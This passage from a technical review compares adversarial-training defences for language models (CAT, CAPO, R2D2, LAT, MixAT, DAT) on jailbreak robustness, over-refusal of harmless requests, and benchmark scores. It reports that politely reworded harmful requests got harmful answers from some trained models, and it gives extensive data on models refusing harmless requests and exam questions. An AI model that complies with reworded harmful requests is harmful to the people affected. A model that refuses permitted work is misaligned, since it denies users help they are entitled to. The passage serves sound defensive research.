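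The Harmless set does catch severe cases. In the original tests, CAT lowered Phi-3-mini's score from 97.5% to 65%, while CAPO lowered it only to 90%. Llama 3 also fell to 65% with CAT, as it did with one version of WARDEN in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. But the set can miss refusals that XSTest catches. After CAT, Qwen2.5 14B answered 92.5% of the Harmless requests but only 52.4% of those in XSTest. The set also has only 40 questions, so the 99% that Xhonneux and colleagues report for Zephyr after CAT is impossible. Dékány and colleagues measured 97.5%, or 39 of 40.

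The LAT version of Llama 3 has the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 99.8% compliance on harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful training requests. When Dékány and colleagues tested the version Sheshadri's team released, it answered all 40 of the Harmless requests but only 63.6% of those in XSTest.

#### A different XSTest scale

Hu and colleagues also used XSTest, but their scores differ from those of Dékány and colleagues by amounts that vary widely between models. The original Llama 3 scored 66.0% in Hu's tests and 98.0% in Dékány's. The released LAT model scored 44.4% and 63.6%, while the released MixAT model trained with GCG scored almost the same in both (45.6% and 47.6%). No simple correction could convert one set of scores into the other, so only comparisons within each paper are meaningful.

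In Hu and colleagues' tests, CAT and DAT each reduced Llama 3's score from 66.0% to 46.4%. Qwen2.5 14B scored 74.8% before this training, 54.4% after CAT, 46.4% after DAT and 38.8% after MixAT with GCG. DAT's extra robustness on Qwen also came with larger drops on the knowledge tests. DAT lowered its ARC-Easy score from 86.2% to 81.6% and its MMLU score from 78.9% to 77.3%, while CAT lowered them to 85.6% and 78.7%.

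### Benchmarks without the chat template

Safety tests normally use the chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation, but the standard versions of MMLU and ARC do not. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that an adversarially trained model may refuse most requests in a conversation and still score well on these benchmarks, because prompts without the template don't trigger the refusals. The published trade-off then combines robustness measured with the template and usefulness measured without it, a combination no user gets.

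They tested this by asking the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template switched on and counting the refusals.

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 20 | 2 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 20 | – | – |
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | 217 | – | 308 |

The CAT version of Zephyr refused 3.8% of the MMLU questions and R2D2 refused 5.4%. If the refused questions were of average difficulty, counting them as wrong would lower the score by about 2.2 points for CAT and 3.3 for R2D2. CAT's loss on MMLU would then grow from 3.6 points to nearly 6. The search for refusals relied on the keyword "Sorry", so it would have missed refusals that didn't use that word.

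Turning on the template doesn't fully solve the problem because of how the benchmarks score answers. ARC treats the listed option with the highest probability as the model's choice. Even a model that would refuse to answer assigns one of the options the highest probability, so the score never shows refusals.

Dékány and colleagues repeated the knowledge tests with the template. Without it, R2D2 had scored 56.1% on MMLU, about the same as the original Zephyr's 56.2%. With it, R2D2 fell to 47.8% and the original to 55.6%. The published CAT model scored 54.8% without the template and 55.2% with it, so its many refusals did not show up in its MMLU score. On ARC-Challenge, however, CAT trailed the original by 4.1 points without the template and 7 with it.

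Llama 3 trained with CAT scored higher than the original model on all three tests when both used the template. Its MMLU score was 59.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original, but the training had halved the number of XSTest requests it answered. A developer who looked only at the knowledge tests might conclude that the training had improved the model.

### Learning the style instead of the harm

The harmful requests in HarmBench are mostly commands, while the ordinary conversations used in training are more varied. A model can therefore reduce its training loss by learning to refuse commands of a certain kind. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this in conversations with their own models and with R2D2. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked "Could you please tell me a story?". The same change of wording also got it to answer a harmful request it had refused as a command.

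This explains why it answered only 42.5% of the requests in the Harmless set (30% in the later test by Dékány and colleagues). It may also explain why R2D2 did reasonably well on MT-Bench, whose questions are phrased differently.

Xhonneux and colleagues then rewrote HarmBench requests politely, without any other attack. The table gives the share that obtained a harmful answer.

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
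|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 0% | 10% | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 15% | – | – |
| Zephyr 7B | 52.5% | 0% | – | 12.5% |

Polite wording alone was thus enough to make some of the trained models comply with harmful requests, but the measured effect is smaller than the anecdotes suggest. R2D2 complied with 5 of 40 polite requests (12.5%), while Dékány and colleagues found that it complied with 3 of 40 plain ones (7.5%). CAPO appears to have made Gemma worse, though the difference would again be only two requests. The true rates may be higher, because Xhonneux and colleagues found several harmful answers that the classifier had marked as safe.

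The version of Zephyr trained with CAT refused every polite harmful request and answered nearly all the harmless commands, so it had not simply learned to refuse commands. But it also refused half of XSTest and 217 exam questions. It seems to have come to rely on a cue such as the request's subject or vocabulary, which is better than grammar but still imprecise.

Adversarial training on text suffixes does not have to produce the refusals seen in the original R2D2 model. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to Llama 2, the model answered 93.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, down from 97.6% before the training. They started from a finished chat model and trained it with a separate refusal for each harmful request instead of one fixed sentence. Either difference could have helped. They didn't run XSTest, which might have revealed other refusals.

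### Settings that trade robustness for usefulness

Developers can adjust several settings before training and one afterwards. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven CAPO versions of Gemma 2B with different perturbation radii (ε) and values of β, which sets the target margin between refusal and harmful reply. The resulting models ranged from very robust but useless to less robust but slightly more useful than the original.

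They again measured robustness by the loss on the harmful reply after a GCG attack, where a higher loss means a more robust model. According to both the paper's main text and its appendix, a larger β makes the model more useful but less robust. As β rose towards 0.5, the loss after the attack fell from 6.1 to 0.8.

The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about the effect of the radius. According to the main text, a larger radius makes the model more robust and less useful. But according to the appendix, raising the radius from 0.0125 to 0.1 lowered the GCG loss from about 14.9 to nearly zero and raised the MMLU score from zero to about 39%, which would mean that training against stronger attacks made the model less robust and more useful.

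The main text is more plausible. The original Gemma scored 38.9% on MMLU, and a GCG loss near zero means that the attack makes the harmful reply almost certain. Together, these figures suggest that the training hardly changed the model, as one would expect at the smallest radius. The appendix has probably swapped the two ends of the range. Even with that corrected, the results don't fit the published CAPO version of Gemma, which used a radius of 0.1 and scored 37.5% on MMLU, not zero. The experiment therefore supports the general direction at most and isn't reliable enough for choosing a radius.

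The number of inner steps and the weight of the KL penalty also affect the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Hu and colleagues varied both on Llama 3 and plotted the XSTest score against robustness to inpainting. DAT had a better trade-off than the earlier methods throughout the range. Even when it answered almost as many harmless requests as the original model, it resisted inpainting about as well as the earlier methods did when they answered fewer. Because DAT trains on inpainting prompts, its advantage is greatest against this attack.

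#### Scaling the adapter after training

All these settings require a new training run for each value. Dékány and colleagues tried a cheaper adjustment that works on a finished model. Because low-rank adaptation keeps its correction AB separate from the original weights W₀, a developer can multiply the correction by a number λ:

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

λ scales the change that training made to the weights, so λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 gives the trained one. If training changed a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, for example, λ = 0.5 gives 0.32 and λ = 1.5 gives 0.36. The model's behaviour may not change in proportion to λ, because its output is not a linear function of its weights.

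In tests of CAT and MixAT versions of Zephyr, with λ set from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, attacks succeeded less often as λ grew, and their success rate fell faster with MixAT. Between 0 and 1, the models lost little usefulness and improved slightly on some tests. Above 1, they began to refuse many harmless requests. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. At every value, MixAT models were about as useful as CAT models or more so.

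This suggests that full-strength training may go further than needed, and that a developer could recover some usefulness by weakening the adapter slightly. The experiment covered only one base model, and its most useful finding concerns MixAT. CAT's robustness grew more slowly with λ, so weakening a CAT adapter would probably reduce protection more. Choosing λ also requires rerunning the compute-intensive attacks at each value.

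### Comparing methods at equal compliance

A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust, so a lower attack success rate is an improvement only if the model remains equally willing to answer harmless requests. Few papers compare models matched on this willingness, but some published models happen to have nearly equal XSTest scores, and the table groups these together.

| Tests by | Model and training | XSTest requests answered | Worst-case attack success |
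|---|---|---|---|
| Dékány and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, CAT on the short schedule | 45.6% | 75% |
| | Zephyr 7B, MixAT, mixing rate 0.6 | 45.6% | 5% |
| Dékány and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, LAT with KL penalty | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| | Zephyr 7B, paraphrases only | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| | Zephyr 7B, MixAT, mixing rate 1 | 93.6% | 12.5% |
| Dékány and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, CAT | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| | Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 47.6% | 15% |
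| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, LAT | 44.4% | 94% |
| | Llama 3 8B, CAT | 46.4% | 88% |
| | Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 45.6% | 77% |
| | Llama 3 8B, DAT | 46.4% | 36% |

Extra refusals therefore can't explain MixAT's lead in the first three groups or DAT's lead in the last. However, as noted earlier, each method does best against attacks that resemble its own training prompts.

The MixAT model with a mixing rate of 1, which trained only on perturbed paraphrases, seems to have the best trade-off. It answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original Zephyr and was far more robust, though it complied with 7.5% of plain harmful requests. Its high XSTest score may also be luck, because it is one of ten runs with different mixing rates, and scores across those runs range from 41.2% to 93.6% without any clear trend.

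This variation between training runs could be useful, however. The three MixAT runs with different seeds all had a worst-case attack success rate of 12.5%, but their XSTest scores differed by more than 25 points. If that pattern holds more widely, a developer could train several models and keep the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests, without giving up robustness. At about $11 per run on Zephyr, this would be cheap. The developer would need a second set of harmless requests to check the chosen model, because its score on the set used to select it would be too favourable. Training on the test requests also inflates the score. Circuit Breakers, a rival defence that redirects a model's internal representations of harmful content, has a high XSTest score, but Hu and colleagues discount it because the training data included XSTest.

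### Work on reducing over-refusal

Over-refusal is also common in models without adversarial training, and most recent remedies were designed for those models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to internal representations that do not separate malicious requests well from harmless requests that look like them. They intervene on these representations to improve the balance between safety and over-refusal. This explanation would fit CAT, whose training pairs harmful requests with refusals but includes no harmless requests chosen to resemble them.

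Adding such requests to the utility data is an obvious remedy. *FalseReject* (2025) provides a dataset for fine-tuning models to answer them using structured reasoning about the context. The fine-tuned models also had slightly lower attack success rates than their baselines under GCG, prefilling and AutoDAN, so reducing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model easier to attack. But this result doesn't show whether the data would preserve CAT's much greater robustness. Fine-tuning a CAT model on the data could undo part of its adversarial training. Including the data in CAT's utility term would avoid this separate fine-tuning stage.

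*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes AdaCD, a method that changes how each token is picked without changing the model's weights. When a model wrongly refuses, tokens that would begin a real answer are often still among its likely candidates. AdaCD raises or lowers the probability of refusal tokens depending on the request. Across five datasets, it reduced refusals of harmless requests that resemble malicious ones by an average of 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious requests by 0.13%. It may work less well on models trained with CAT, because CAT makes one fixed refusal very likely and could push the alternatives out of the list of candidates.

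A third approach has the model reason before it answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to think through the unsafe readings of an ambiguous request without letting them determine the final reply. The trained model was also better at resisting attacks on its reasoning, such as prefilling. CAT instead teaches the model to go straight to "Sorry, I can't do that," without reasoning first.

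To disturb unrelated behaviour as little as possible during training, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) uses a mask so that the perturbation removes only the refusal-related features of a hidden layer.

### Abilities that remain untested

The papers that introduced CAT, MixAT and DAT report no separate results for programming, mathematical reasoning or long conversations. MMLU and ARC mainly test knowledge, and an MT-Bench average can hide a large loss in one kind of task. Long conversations are a particular concern because the training examples are short. Xhonneux and colleagues cut every text off at 256 tokens for CAT and 128 for CAPO, and Hu and colleagues used 128 for DAT. The utility term therefore protects the opening of an ordinary answer but does not train the model on long documents or the later turns of a conversation.
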